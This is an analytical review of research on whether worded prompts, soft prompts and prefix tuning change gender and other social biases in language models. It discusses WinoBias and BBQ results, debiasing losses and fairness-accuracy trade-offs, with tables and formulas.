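Researchers can test whether a worded prompt changes a model's bias by running the same model with and without the prompt. A team at Apple did this in two linked studies, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) and the larger *Bias after Prompting*. Both found that ordinary prompts left the pattern of a model's stereotypes almost unchanged, but neither tested soft prompts.

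### The bias transfer hypothesis

In 2022, Steed and colleagues gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that social biases a model learns in pretraining reappear in its behaviour after someone adapts it to a task. Developers should start from the least biased model available if the hypothesis is true. Otherwise, the original model's bias is a poor guide, and only tests of the adapted model matter.

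Most of the early studies fine-tuned BERT and similar models, and they found only a weak link between a model's intrinsic bias and its bias on the task. Mackraz and colleagues list Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) and Steed and colleagues among the studies with this finding. However, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that debiasing a model before fine-tuning it for tasks such as hate speech detection could make the final classifier fairer, even with no further debiasing. The nationality errors that Ladhak and colleagues reported closely followed BART's associations before tuning, which also points towards transfer.

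Some of this disagreement may come from the measurements. A study might measure intrinsic bias by the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped sentences, and task bias by running a classifier over text the model writes. A weak correlation could mean that the bias changed, or only that the two tests measure different things. In 2022, Delobelle and colleagues blamed the conflicting results on such mismatches.

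### One measure for both conditions

The Apple team therefore used the same measure with and without a prompt. They tested chat versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023 or 2024, on the WinoBias benchmark. Each of its 3,160 sentences contains two occupations and a pronoun, and the model must identify whom the pronoun refers to. In half of the sentences the pronoun could refer to either person, and in the other half only one reading makes sense.

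Without a prompt, the model continues a text. In the zero-shot condition, it gets the instruction "Choose the right option for the question using the context below" and three options in random order: the two occupations and "Unknown". In the few-shot condition, three worked examples come before the instruction and options.

Each occupation gets a selection bias score:

selection bias = share of "he" sentences in which the model picks the occupation − share of "she" sentences in which it does

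If a model picks the mechanic in 70% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 30% of those with a female one, the mechanic's score is +40 points. The model's overall bias is the average size of the 40 occupations' scores, ignoring their signs. Transfer is the Pearson correlation between the scores without a prompt (x) and with one (y):

ρ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where i runs over the occupations, each measured with five random seeds, and x̄ and ȳ are averages.

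| Model | Bias, no prompt | Bias, zero-shot | Bias, few-shot | Correlation, zero-shot | Correlation, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | – | 29.2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The table omits Mistral's zero-shot bias because the published figures are identical to those for Llama 3 8B, probably through a copying mistake.

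Llama 3 8B also did the task with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The correlation was again 0.98. *Bias after Prompting* describes chain-of-thought as the fairest kind of prompt, but its own results show more bias with it (34.4 points) than with the plain zero-shot prompt (27.8).

### What a high correlation means

A high correlation means that the occupations keep roughly the same order and relative spacing, but the size of the bias can still change. If four occupations score −40, −20, 20 and 40 without a prompt and −20, −10, 10 and 20 with one, the correlation is 1 even though every bias has halved. Something similar happened in Llama 3 70B, where a zero-shot prompt cut the average bias by more than half.

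In the smaller Llama, the improvement came entirely from sentences that have a correct answer, where bias fell from 27.7 points to 7.3. On ambiguous sentences, bias rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7. Falcon showed the same pattern. The prompt seems to have made these two models better at interpreting sentences without reducing their use of stereotypes when a sentence was ambiguous.

The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because WinoBias uses 20 occupations in which men are the majority and 20 in which women are. Suppose that the male-dominated jobs score about +30 and the female-dominated ones about −30 in both conditions, with a standard deviation of 10 points around each figure. The correlation would be 30² ÷ (30² + 10²) = 0.90, even if the variation in one condition were unrelated to the variation in the other. So a correlation above 0.9 mainly shows that the model still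 links mechanics with men and receptionists with women, and is weaker evidence that the *most* stereotyped jobs stay the most stereotyped.

The team also compared Mistral and Falcon before and after the fine-tuning that turned them into chat models. Without a prompt, the scores before and after correlated at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. This fine-tuning changes the weights, so a strong link is not limited to frozen models. The weak links in the older studies may be due more to their mismatched measures, or to BERT, than to fine-tuning itself.

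### Age, religion and other attributes

For attributes other than gender, the team used the questions in BBQ-Lite whose text contains the answer. The score was the share of a group's selections that came in reply to negative questions, such as who was rude, so 0.5 means no bias. These are the correlations for Llama 3 8B:

| Attribute | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 0.99 | 1.00 |
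| Age | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Physical appearance | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Nationality | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The near-perfect figure for age is almost meaningless because the benchmark has only two age groups, old and not old, and a straight line always fits two points. Repeating the test with five seeds adds points but no new groups, so the result shows little more than that the bias stayed in the same direction.

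The team reports only attributes with statistically conclusive results, which leaves out disability, gender identity and race. Weak correlations are less likely to be conclusive, so the remaining six attributes probably make bias seem to carry over more reliably than it does. Even among these six, the correlations for nationality and sexual orientation are low enough that a prompt could considerably change which groups do worst.

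### Prompts meant to raise or lower bias

Mackraz and colleagues tried eleven prompts that asked for fairness and four that asked for bias, and published the most effective of each. Asking for an answer that "embraces misogyny and gender bias" raised Falcon's zero-shot bias from 28.2 to 39.5 points. The fairness prompts had much less effect, lowering the bias from 27.8 to 25.8 in Llama 3 8B and raising it slightly in Falcon and the larger Llama. Every correlation stayed at 0.92 or above.

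Worked examples had more effect. Llama 3 8B had a bias of 30.6 points when given 100 examples that fitted the stereotypes, and 15.1 points when given 100 that contradicted them and were weighted towards the occupations on which the model was most biased. The correlations were 0.97 and 0.91 respectively, so the bias was about half as large with the contradicting examples but followed much the same pattern.

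*Bias after Prompting* then compared several published debiasing methods and one of its own. Each cell in the table gives the bias in points, with the correlation in brackets.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 (0.98) | 9.9 (0.94) | 28.2 (0.97) | – (0.98) |
| Fairness instruction | 25.8 (0.96) | 11.8 (0.94) | 29.7 (0.98) | 27.1 (0.98) |
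| Explain stereotypes, then answer | 29.0 (0.97) | 9.0 (0.92) | 30.9 (0.97) | 27.3 (0.98) |
| Neutral placeholders first | 5.7 (0.69) | 6.0 (0.88) | 18.0 (0.93) | 16.4 (0.95) |
| "All" reversed stereotypes | 18.1 (−0.62) | 29.0 (−0.80) | 15.5 (0.87) | 15.9 (−0.56) |
| "Most" reversed stereotypes | 9.3 (−0.47) | 18.1 (−0.74) | 12.3 (0.58) | 19.9 (−0.62) |

In the placeholder method, the model first answers a version of the question with neutral terms and then gets the original. The team's own method starts the prompt with a false generalisation about the occupations in the question, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. As a control, they tried irrelevant sentences such as "all people are alive", which left the bias at about 29 points in Llama 3 8B.

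The team correctly concludes that no strategy consistently broke the transfer, by which they mean lowering the correlation below 0.7 in every model. But this understates the benefit of the placeholders, which greatly reduced the bias in all four models. A job applicant is better off facing a bias of 6 points than one of 28, even if the pattern is the same. Accuracy declined only modestly except in Falcon, where it fell from 93% to 77%.

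Reversed stereotypes broke the transfer in three of the four models by turning the correlation negative. In Llama 3 70B, however, they also tripled the bias, because the model began to favor men for stereotypically female jobs and women for stereotypically male ones.

On BBQ-Lite, low correlations often came with a loss of accuracy. A prompt that told Llama 3 8B to act as an unbiased person and review its answers lowered the correlation for sexual orientation from 0.47 to 0.02, but accuracy dropped from 92% to 54%. If a prompt keeps a model from processing the question properly, the model will lose its earlier pattern of bias as well as its accuracy.

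### Why soft prompts may behave differently

These results may not apply to soft prompts, even though the weights are frozen in both cases. An instruction to choose the right option contains no information about men, women or jobs, whereas a soft prompt is fitted to thousands of examples, and training can build in any association that helps to predict their labels. In this respect, a soft prompt is more like the 100 worked examples, which changed the bias substantially, than like a neutral instruction.

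One sentence was enough to reverse the model's stereotypes, which also rules out the simplest argument for inheritance, that a model with frozen weights must keep its pattern of bias. A soft prompt can do things that short texts cannot, so there is no reason to think it is more limited, although ordinary training would rarely produce one that reverses stereotypes.

The evidence on learned prompts is mixed. Tian and colleagues' clearest gaps in sentiment also appeared with worded prompts, which suggests the bias was inherited, but bias before and after tuning was only weakly related in Huang and colleagues' prefix-tuned summarisers. Huang and colleagues compared different models, whereas the Apple team compared 40 occupations within one model, so the two comparisons are not equivalent. Someone could test this directly with little effort by training a soft prompt on ordinary pronoun questions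 and calculating the same 40 scores with and without it.

### How far wording and placement can move bias

Small changes to a text prompt can change measured bias, often in a direction the writer did not intend. In *Thinking Fair and Slow*, Furniturewala, Jandial and colleagues (2024) put a statement that the following text is unbiased before StereoSet sentences. (They call this "prefix prompting", but the prefix is ordinary text, unrelated to prefix tuning.) The stereotype score, for which 50% is ideal, rose in all four models, for example from 64.8% to 66.9% in Llama-2.

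A longer procedure worked better. The model wrote a text, stated what the text implied about the group, and then rewrote it in light of that implication. This lowered the score in every model, to about 60% in Llama-2. These are old models, and the benefit of such methods may not extend to other tests. When the Apple team had Llama 3 8B revise its own answers, a simpler method from Furniturewala and colleagues, the model's bias on WinoBias rose slightly.

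Fairness instructions remain unreliable in newer models. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice for people in India, tested a fairness instruction on salary estimates. The instruction reduced bias in many models but increased it in others. Gemini 3 Flash was the least biased model with or without it, so the choice of model mattered more than the instruction. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* also reports that it is hard to find one handwritten instruction that works across models.

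The format of a prompt also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) asked models to speak as members of different groups. Indicating the group through a name and framing the task as an interview reduced the differences between groups on most measures of open-ended text in two OLMo 2 models. Results for the other models were mixed.

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, studied where information about the user appears. Developers can put it in the system prompt, instructions that users normally don't see, or users can mention it themselves. The researchers told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians or socialists, and asked for a 200-word description of each group. A classifier scored how negative each description was. For each described group, they calculated the difference between the highest and lowest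 scores across user identities, then averaged these differences.

The average range was wider with system prompts in five of the six models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.127 for GPT-4o and practically zero for GPT-4o-mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude wrote that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the user said the same thing about themselves, it described centrists neutrally.

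However, the two prompts differed in wording as well as placement. The system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", whereas the user only wrote "I am" followed by the identity. That instruction could account for some of the effect, perhaps most of it. The experiment shows that a hidden block of text can strongly influence what a model writes about other groups, but it doesn't isolate the effect of position.

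Neumann and colleagues also had the models rank four cases for scarce resources. In one organ transplant scenario, the user's race had no bearing on who needed the organ. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user said they were Black. When the system prompt gave this identity instead, the model imitated African-American English and ranked them A, C, B, D. One of the six pairs changed order, giving a rank correlation of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

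### Worded prompts searched for accuracy alone

None of these prompts came from a search for better task performance. The closest equivalent to ordinary soft prompt training would be to have a program search for the wording that gives the highest task accuracy, ignoring fairness, and then compare bias before and after. Such experiments seem to be rare.

Lu and colleagues' small test of film recommendations comes closest in design. The optimised instructions modestly changed the difference between the lists for men and women. One of the handwritten versions differed from the optimised one only in the system prompt, so any change between those two was due to the new instructions.

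Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, ran a much larger set of searches with Gemma 3 12B. The task was to detect toxic comments, each of which mentioned one of eight identities. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on toxic comments and accuracy on harmless ones. One experiment had 27 searches. Nine chose the final prompt by overall accuracy alone, and the other 18 used measures that favour the worst-off group.

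Eight searches returned the original prompt. None of the 19 new prompts significantly improved overall accuracy or balanced accuracy for the worst-off identity, so the experiment can't show what happens to fairness when a search for accuracy succeeds. The paper also counts only improvements, so its results would not reveal a prompt that made the classifier worse for one group, and it does not report the nine accuracy-only searches separately.

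With the original wording of one prompt in their main experiment, the classifier wrongly flagged 47% of harmless comments that mentioned Black people and caught 82% of the toxic ones. With the new wording, it wrongly flagged 25% and caught 61%. Balanced accuracy for this group barely changed, from 67.7% to 67.9%. This search used a measure that favours weak groups, but a search for accuracy alone would have had almost no basis, on these comments, for choosing between the two prompts, even though the difference is large for people whose harmless posts keep being removed.

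Editing a single sentence of the prompt can produce such shifts, without an elaborate search. Marchenko and Somov also tested eleven versions of a prompt that differed only in the sentence telling the model what to do when it is unsure. Depending on the version, the classifier flagged between 41% and 61% of harmless comments mentioning White people.

A prompt's effects also depended heavily on the model. The researchers gave 25 optimised prompts to GPT-4o-mini and measured the change in accuracy on whichever class the model handled worse, toxic or harmless. These changes had a correlation of only 0.28 with the changes in Gemma. Random error can't explain the mismatch, because each model's results were almost perfectly consistent between two halves of the test set. A developer who moves an optimised prompt to a new model therefore has to measure the new model's errors.

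## Prefixes and prompts trained to reduce bias

Optimising a prompt for accuracy changes bias only as a side effect. Several teams have instead trained prompts to reduce bias while trying to preserve the model's abilities. Some change the training text, and others add a fairness term to the loss, as Dong and colleagues and Dai and colleagues did for classifiers. Most of this work concerns gender, and most of the models are small or old.

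### Swapping group words in the training text

Like Dong and colleagues' method, counterfactual data augmentation uses swapped copies of sentences, but it keeps the ordinary loss and changes only the training data to reduce bias. Adding "She is a doctor" for every "He is a doctor", for example, makes "doctor" occur equally often with both pronouns.

Swaps among three or more groups need extra rules. In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz allow "The church is next to the mosque" to become "The mosque is next to the synagogue", but not "The synagogue is next to the synagogue", because that would merge two religions into one. If a sentence has several words for one religion, they must all change to words for the same new religion.

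They applied this method to English Wikipedia and used a fifth of the resulting text to train BERT-base and GPT-2 small. The prefixes and prompts for gender had 16 positions. They searched for a good learning rate for each method, and the rates they chose for prompt tuning were 100 to 1,000 times those for full fine-tuning. Their comparison therefore avoids the shared learning rates that make the chat-model results hard to interpret.

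The table gives averages over five runs. The unbiased value is 50 for both stereotype scores. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model and method | CrowS-Pairs, gender | StereoSet, gender | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untuned | 57.25 | 60.28 | 5.2 |
| BERT, full fine-tuning | 56.11 | 56.43 | 5.5 |
| BERT, prefix tuning | 53.59 | 57.82 | 4.4 |
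| BERT, prompt tuning | 57.56 | 58.07 | 4.6 |
| BERT, adapters | 51.68 | 56.04 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2, untuned | 56.87 | 62.65 | 29.7 |
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning | 55.88 | 61.88 | 81.8 |
| GPT-2, prefix tuning | 54.73 | 61.35 | 31.4 |
| GPT-2, prompt tuning | 54.12 | 61.30 | 30.6 |
| GPT-2, adapters | 52.29 | 60.33 | 35.3 |

Prefix tuning significantly lowered all four stereotype scores. Prompt tuning lowered three and made no real difference to BERT's CrowS-Pairs score. Adapters did best on all four. The improvements are modest. CrowS-Pairs has only 262 pairs about gender, so the drop from 57.25 to 53.59 means BERT gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in about ten fewer pairs.

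The layout of the training text could undo the benefit. When Xie and Lukasiewicz trained GPT-2 on passages of 1,024 tokens instead of single sentences, prefix tuning raised its CrowS-Pairs score from 56.9 to 58.4, and adapters raised it to 59.9. They suspect that the swapped words in a long passage have too little effect on the loss, which is averaged over every token. With web text passages of the same length, prefix tuning lowered the score to 53.4. These are single runs, but they make it risky to credit a result to the tuning method alone.

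### Why the religion scores rose

For religion, the same approach partly backfired:

| Method | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | BERT, StereoSet | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 62.86 | 59.70 | 62.86 | 63.26 |
| Full fine-tuning | 65.33 | 60.76 | 54.86 | 64.36 |
| Prefix tuning | 72.76 | 60.61 | 60.95 | 65.16 |
| Prompt tuning | 83.05 | 60.07 | 58.29 | 64.89 |
| Adapters | 68.00 | 58.93 | 62.10 | 62.05 |

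BERT preferred the stereotyped sentence in 66 of 105 pairs about religion before tuning, about 76 after prefix tuning and about 87 after prompt tuning.

Xie and Lukasiewicz blame the word lists. The gender list has more than 50 pairs, from "he" and "she" to "policeman" and "policewoman", while the lists for religion and race have six sets of three words each. Some of the words, such as "black" and "white", have other meanings, so swapping them automatically can produce nonsense.

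Poor lists don't explain a rise of 20 points very well, though they would explain why training failed to help. GPT-2 learned from text made with the same list, and its CrowS-Pairs score fell. BERT's score rose by only 2.5 points after full fine-tuning on that text, so something about prompt tuning must have contributed. One possible cause is the prompt's length. Its 384 vectors took up three quarters of the 512 positions that BERT can handle, and the test sentences are short, so the vectors may have outweighed the words, but no experiment has checked this.

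BERT's StereoSet score for religion hardly changed, so we can't conclude that the prompt made BERT far more prejudiced about religion in general. The two benchmarks also gave different results for race. Prefix tuning lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for race from 62.3 to 57.4 but not its StereoSet score. For GPT-2, it lowered only the StereoSet score. In the tests on race and religion, only prompt tuning of GPT-2 on race significantly lowered both scores.

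Self-Debias, which requires no training, did better on several of these tests. It gives the model a written description of a bias, finds the words that the description makes more likely, and reduces their probability. It lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs scores to 56.2 for religion and 56.7 for race, but somewhat increased perplexity.

### Losses for several forms of bias

Wang and Demberg (2024), in *A Parameter-Efficient Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Stereotypical Bias in Language Models*, argue that one loss catches only one form of bias. They trained a ten-position prefix for GPT-2 small with four:

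- The language modelling loss is the ordinary one, on 13,995 pairs of news sentences with the gender words swapped.
- The neutralisation loss compares what the model predicts after "he worked as a" and after "she worked as a". It is zero when the two predictions match.
- The token-level equalising loss compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" after a neutral phrase such as "The programmer said that".
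- The sequence-level equalising loss compares the probabilities of a whole sentence and its swapped copy.

The neutralisation and equalising losses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

For the equalising losses, q is an even split. If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.8 and "she" 0.2, the loss is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. At 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.02. Wang and Demberg apply the token-level loss only where nothing earlier in the sentence has indicated a gender, because the model should prefer "actress" to "actor" after "The little girl is actually a famous".

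The neutralisation loss averages the two predictions and takes the mean KL divergence of each from that average. If "doctor" and "nurse" have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 after "he" and the reverse after "she", the average is 0.5 for each word and the loss is 0.08. The prefix minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = language modelling + 50 × neutralisation + 200 × token-level + 250 × sequence-level

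Wang and Demberg picked these weights for the best result on the validation part of StereoSet, which may flatter the StereoSet scores somewhat.

With the prefix, GPT-2's gender score fell from 62.6 to 55.7 on StereoSet's single-sentence items and from 56.9 to 51.5 on CrowS-Pairs. Most of the improvement came from the equalising losses. With the language modelling loss alone, which amounts to counterfactual data augmentation, the StereoSet score was 61.0, close to the 61.35 that Xie and Lukasiewicz got. Adding the neutralisation loss lowered it to 60.8, then the token-level equalising loss lowered it to 57.3 and the sequence-level one to 55.7. The prefix worked much better here than full fine-tuning, which lowered the score only to 61.6 with the same four losses.

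The text that GPT-2 wrote with this prefix is less impressive. Wang and Demberg had it continue phrases such as "The woman worked as", and a classifier rated how favourably each text portrayed its subject. The difference in ratings between men and women fell from 0.170 to 0.052, but the model also wrote more about the subjects in its news training data. Politics, academia and scientific research came up as jobs in 24 of 100 sentences, compared with 11 before. The model mixed up genders more often, as in "The man was well-known for her role in the campaign", and it still mentioned women's husbands much more than men's wives.

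The method also worked on larger models, though less reliably. The StereoSet score fell from 68.7 to 56.5 for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and from 69.1 to 61.2 for Llama-2 7B. After the worst training runs, Llama-2's choices were almost random.

### A prompt that averages the groups

In *Prompting Fairness*, Chisca, Rad and Lemnaru (2024) trained prompts of only three vectors for BERT and RoBERTa. They wrote 159 sentence templates, mostly about jobs, such as "___ works as a ___". A program fills the first blank with "he" or "she", and the model predicts the second.

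The target for each word is the average of the original model's probabilities for the two genders. If the original model gives "nurse" a probability of 2% after "he works as a" and 10% after "she works as a", the target is 6% for both. The loss is the KL divergence between the tuned model's predictions and these targets, summed over the templates. If "nurse" and "any other word" were the only two outcomes, the original model would have a loss of 0.019 for "he" and 0.012 for "she".

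Some words should still depend on gender. For "waiter" and "waitress", the method averages the probability of "waiter" for men with that of "waitress" for women, and each word keeps its own gender. Without this step, BERT scored better on StereoSet (57.6 instead of 58.5), but it completed "He was an efficient ___" with "woman".

The effect of the full method was small. BERT's score fell from 60.3 to between 58.5 and 58.9, and RoBERTa's from 66.3 to between 63.9 and 65.5, depending on the prompts' starting values. Prompts for BERT worked best when they started from words such as "women", "queen" and "girl", and prompts for RoBERTa when they started from neutral words such as "tree", "stone" and "lake". The scores for language modelling and race barely changed, while those for religion varied a good deal between runs.

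### Income and credit predictions

Stereotype scores are little help in judging a model's decisions. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues had models from 2023 and 2024 make predictions about people from short descriptions that included their sex. One task used Adult, a 1994 US census dataset, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The other tasks concerned credit risk in Germany, and public health insurance and income in New York.

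Their soft prompt has 50 vectors, which start as the embeddings of written task instructions. The loss has two parts:

loss = task loss + 0.5 × |average probability of a positive answer for men − the same average for women|

If a batch has averages of 0.30 for men and 0.10 for women, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. To simulate a developer who has no labelled data, the team trained on 1,000 examples labelled by the untuned model. The task loss therefore keeps the model close to its original answers, while the penalty reduces the gap between the groups' averages.

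The team compared this with two alternatives that use ordinary text. In one, a language model rewrites a fairness instruction 100 times and is given the parity that earlier versions achieved. In the other, the prompt contains worked examples of similar people of the same sex, and the team varies how many have positive answers, deliberately showing the model different evidence for men and for women.

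Each cell gives accuracy and then the demographic parity ratio, for which 1 is parity.

| Model and method | Adult | German credit | Health coverage | New York income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untuned | 0.83, 0.36 | 0.62, 0.82 | 0.67, 0.49 | 0.76, 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B, soft prompt | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.97 | 0.56, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, searched instruction | 0.81, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.66, 0.94 | 0.71, 0.92 |
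| Mistral 7B, worked examples | 0.80, 0.93 | 0.57, 0.95 | 0.66, 0.93 | 0.76, 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.56, 0.80 | 0.62, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, soft prompt | 0.73, 0.94 | 0.66, 0.97 | 0.59, 0.97 | 0.69, 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B, searched instruction | 0.77, 0.94 | 0.57, 0.95 | 0.67, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, worked examples | 0.76, 0.94 | 0.63, 0.91 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.73, 0.90 |

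The soft prompt raised parity in seven of the eight cases. The largest gain was for Mistral on Adult, where the ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.90 but accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.75. About three quarters of the people in the full Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a program that never predicted a high income would be about as accurate. Worked examples achieved slightly better parity with an accuracy of 0.80. The searched instruction kept accuracy at 0.81 but reached a parity of only 0.55.

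The soft prompt was less accurate than the searched instruction in six of the table's eight cases. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that soft prompt tuning may be too sensitive to its settings, or may be harmed by the labels that the model generated itself.

The reported figures probably overstate parity for every method. The team had only 50 labelled examples for checking accuracy, so they used parity on the test set to choose which prompts to report. Some of the chosen prompts will have had high parity on the people in that set by luck. The overstatement may be larger for the text-based methods because they had more candidates, with 100 instructions and 36 mixtures of examples against 20 passes of soft prompt training.

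### When fairness costs accuracy

As with the toxicity classifier, even a perfect predictor can fail demographic parity, and correcting this lowers accuracy. Suppose that 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women earn more than $50,000. To give each group 20 positive answers, a perfect classifier would have to reject ten high-earning men and accept ten lower-earning women, making 20 errors in 200 predictions and reducing its accuracy to 90%. No classifier with equal positive rates can be more accurate on these people.

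Real models are imperfect, so they can often improve on both accuracy and parity. On health coverage, the searched instruction raised Llama's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.67 and its parity from 0.73 to 0.96. On German credit, the soft prompts improved both measures for both models. Mistral's large loss on Adult therefore reflects this particular prompt as well as any unavoidable conflict between the two measures.

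Improving one kind of fairness can also worsen another. When the soft prompt raised Llama's parity on Adult from 0.78 to 0.94, its equalized odds ratio, which compares error rates between men and women, fell from 0.90 to 0.84. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) formally analyse the trade-off for a different technique, which puts fairness constraints on the reward models that score answers during a chat model's training. They prove that the fairness carries over to the chat model.

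Debiasing with a prefix can make a language model less knowledgeable or less fluent. After gender debiasing with a prefix, BERT had the right answer among its top ten predictions for 22.5% of the questions in one factual test, down from 28.7%. GPT-2 improved slightly on the same test, perhaps because the debiasing involved further training on Wikipedia text. Wang and Demberg's prefix raised GPT-2's perplexity from 30 to 47.

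### Searching for instructions that reduce bias

A soft prompt fits only the model it was trained on, and a developer who reaches a model through a company's interface usually can't supply one at all. FaIRMaker, which Xu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Search and Refinement*, describe, uses ordinary text instead. It starts from about 8,000 questions related to gender, each with a better and a worse answer, and searches for a string of tokens that minimises

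−log p(better answer) + α × log p(worse answer),

where α sets how much the worse answer counts. The search begins with random tokens and replaces one at a time, with the gradient suggesting candidates.

The resulting strings are mostly gibberish with a few recognisable words, such as "Stern response". A second model therefore learns to turn them into readable instructions suited to each question. This also helps because fixed debiasing text can intrude on answers to unrelated questions. When Xu and colleagues put a sentence about a male dental hygienist called Austin in front of every question, a model asked about credit cards began to write about Austin.

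On BBQ's gender questions, FaIRMaker lowered the bias scores of all four open models tested, and cut six of the eight scores by more than half. The weakest result was for Qwen2 on disambiguated questions, where the score fell from 4.64 to 2.93 on what must be a percentage scale. Xu and colleagues also tried the gibberish strings alone on one model, which reduced bias by less. They don't report accuracy on these questions, so the lower scores on ambiguous ones may only reflect more "unknown" answers.

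Answers to ordinary questions were about as good as before or better, as judged by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the better answers in their training data were better written as well as less biased, so part of the apparent fairness gain may be a gain in quality.

### Soft prompts as safety patches

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies ship soft prompts as small fixes between model releases. Each patch has 50 vectors. It is trained first to imitate a safer model's answers, and then with direct preference optimisation, using the safer model's answer as the better one and the original model's as the worse.

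For gender, the safer model was a version of the same model trained with a debiasing method to use neutral language. The patch reduced the share of Llama-2 7B's sentences containing a gendered word from 66% to 1%. The imbalance between male and female pronouns in the model's next-word predictions fell less, from 0.63 to 0.49. A written instruction to be fair and unbiased had little effect.

A model can score well on this measure by avoiding mention of gender, so the drop from 66% to 1% does not show that the bias was nearly eliminated. A model would score very badly if it called half of all nurses "he" and half of all engineers "she", or if it correctly wrote "she" about a particular woman. The patched text was also more repetitive.

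Patches for different problems interfered with each other. When Arif and colleagues averaged a toxicity patch and a bias patch, the result barely reduced either problem. Training one patch on toxicity and then on bias worked better and cut gendered sentences to 3%, but the share of test prompts that led to toxic text rose from 43% to 58%. A company that adds a fairness goal to an existing prompt would need to check that the prompt still does everything else it was supposed to do.

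### Prompts trained without a fairness goal

These experiments show that a learned prompt can change a frozen model's measured bias, but not that ordinary tuning does so. The successful prompts were all trained with data or a loss that favoured balance, which a prompt trained to label product reviews, for example, would not have. But some of the papers do include prompts trained without a fairness goal.

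Xie and Lukasiewicz also tested models on the pronoun questions in WinoBias. They started from the original BERT and GPT-2, not the debiased models, and tuned them on WinoBias's development questions, so the prompts were trained only for this task. The table gives scores on the harder sentences, which have no grammatical clue to the answer and on which guessing would score about 50.

| Model and method | Fits the stereotype | Contradicts it | Difference |
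|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full fine-tuning | 70.95 | 68.04 | 2.91 |
| BERT, prefix tuning | 65.08 | 64.57 | 0.51 |
| BERT, prompt tuning | 56.56 | 53.33 | 3.23 |
| BERT, adapters | 66.50 | 65.99 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning | 63.33 | 63.47 | −0.14 |
| GPT-2, prefix tuning | 51.66 | 52.79 | −1.13 |
| GPT-2, prompt tuning | 53.46 | 52.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-2, adapters | 60.70 | 59.96 | 0.74 |

Prefix tuning looks fairer than full fine-tuning for BERT, but each half of the test has only about 400 sentences, so the two differences amount to roughly two and twelve sentences, and each comes from a single run. With GPT-2, both kinds of learned prompt scored barely above chance. Wang and Demberg also trained a prefix for the original GPT-2 on WinoBias, using a different prefix length and number of training passes, and got a difference of +2.64 where Xie and Lukasiewicz got −1.13. These results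 are too unstable to show in which direction a prompt shifts bias.

WinoBias is also better suited to reducing bias than the customer data most companies have, because its sentences come in pairs that differ only in the pronoun. A model that relies on stereotypes gets half of them wrong, so the ordinary task loss penalizes that reliance.

The toxicity patch is a better example of a side effect. Arif and colleagues trained it without regard to gender, but the share of sentences with gendered words rose from 66% to 70% and the pronoun imbalance rose from 0.63 to 0.69. These changes are small and come from one patch, so another training run might reverse them. The instructions that Lu and colleagues optimised had similarly modest effects.

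A prompt can change bias scores without any training. As a control, Wang and Demberg put a random prefix in front of GPT-2. Its gender score on StereoSet's single-sentence items fell from 62.6 to 59.2, and the difference in how favourably it portrayed men and women fell from 0.170 to 0.083. Its CrowS-Pairs score rose slightly. The random prefix also damaged the model, which ranked a meaningful StereoSet continuation above a meaningless one 82% of the time, down from 92%. A study of ordinary tuning without this control could easily report such a change as an effect of the training.

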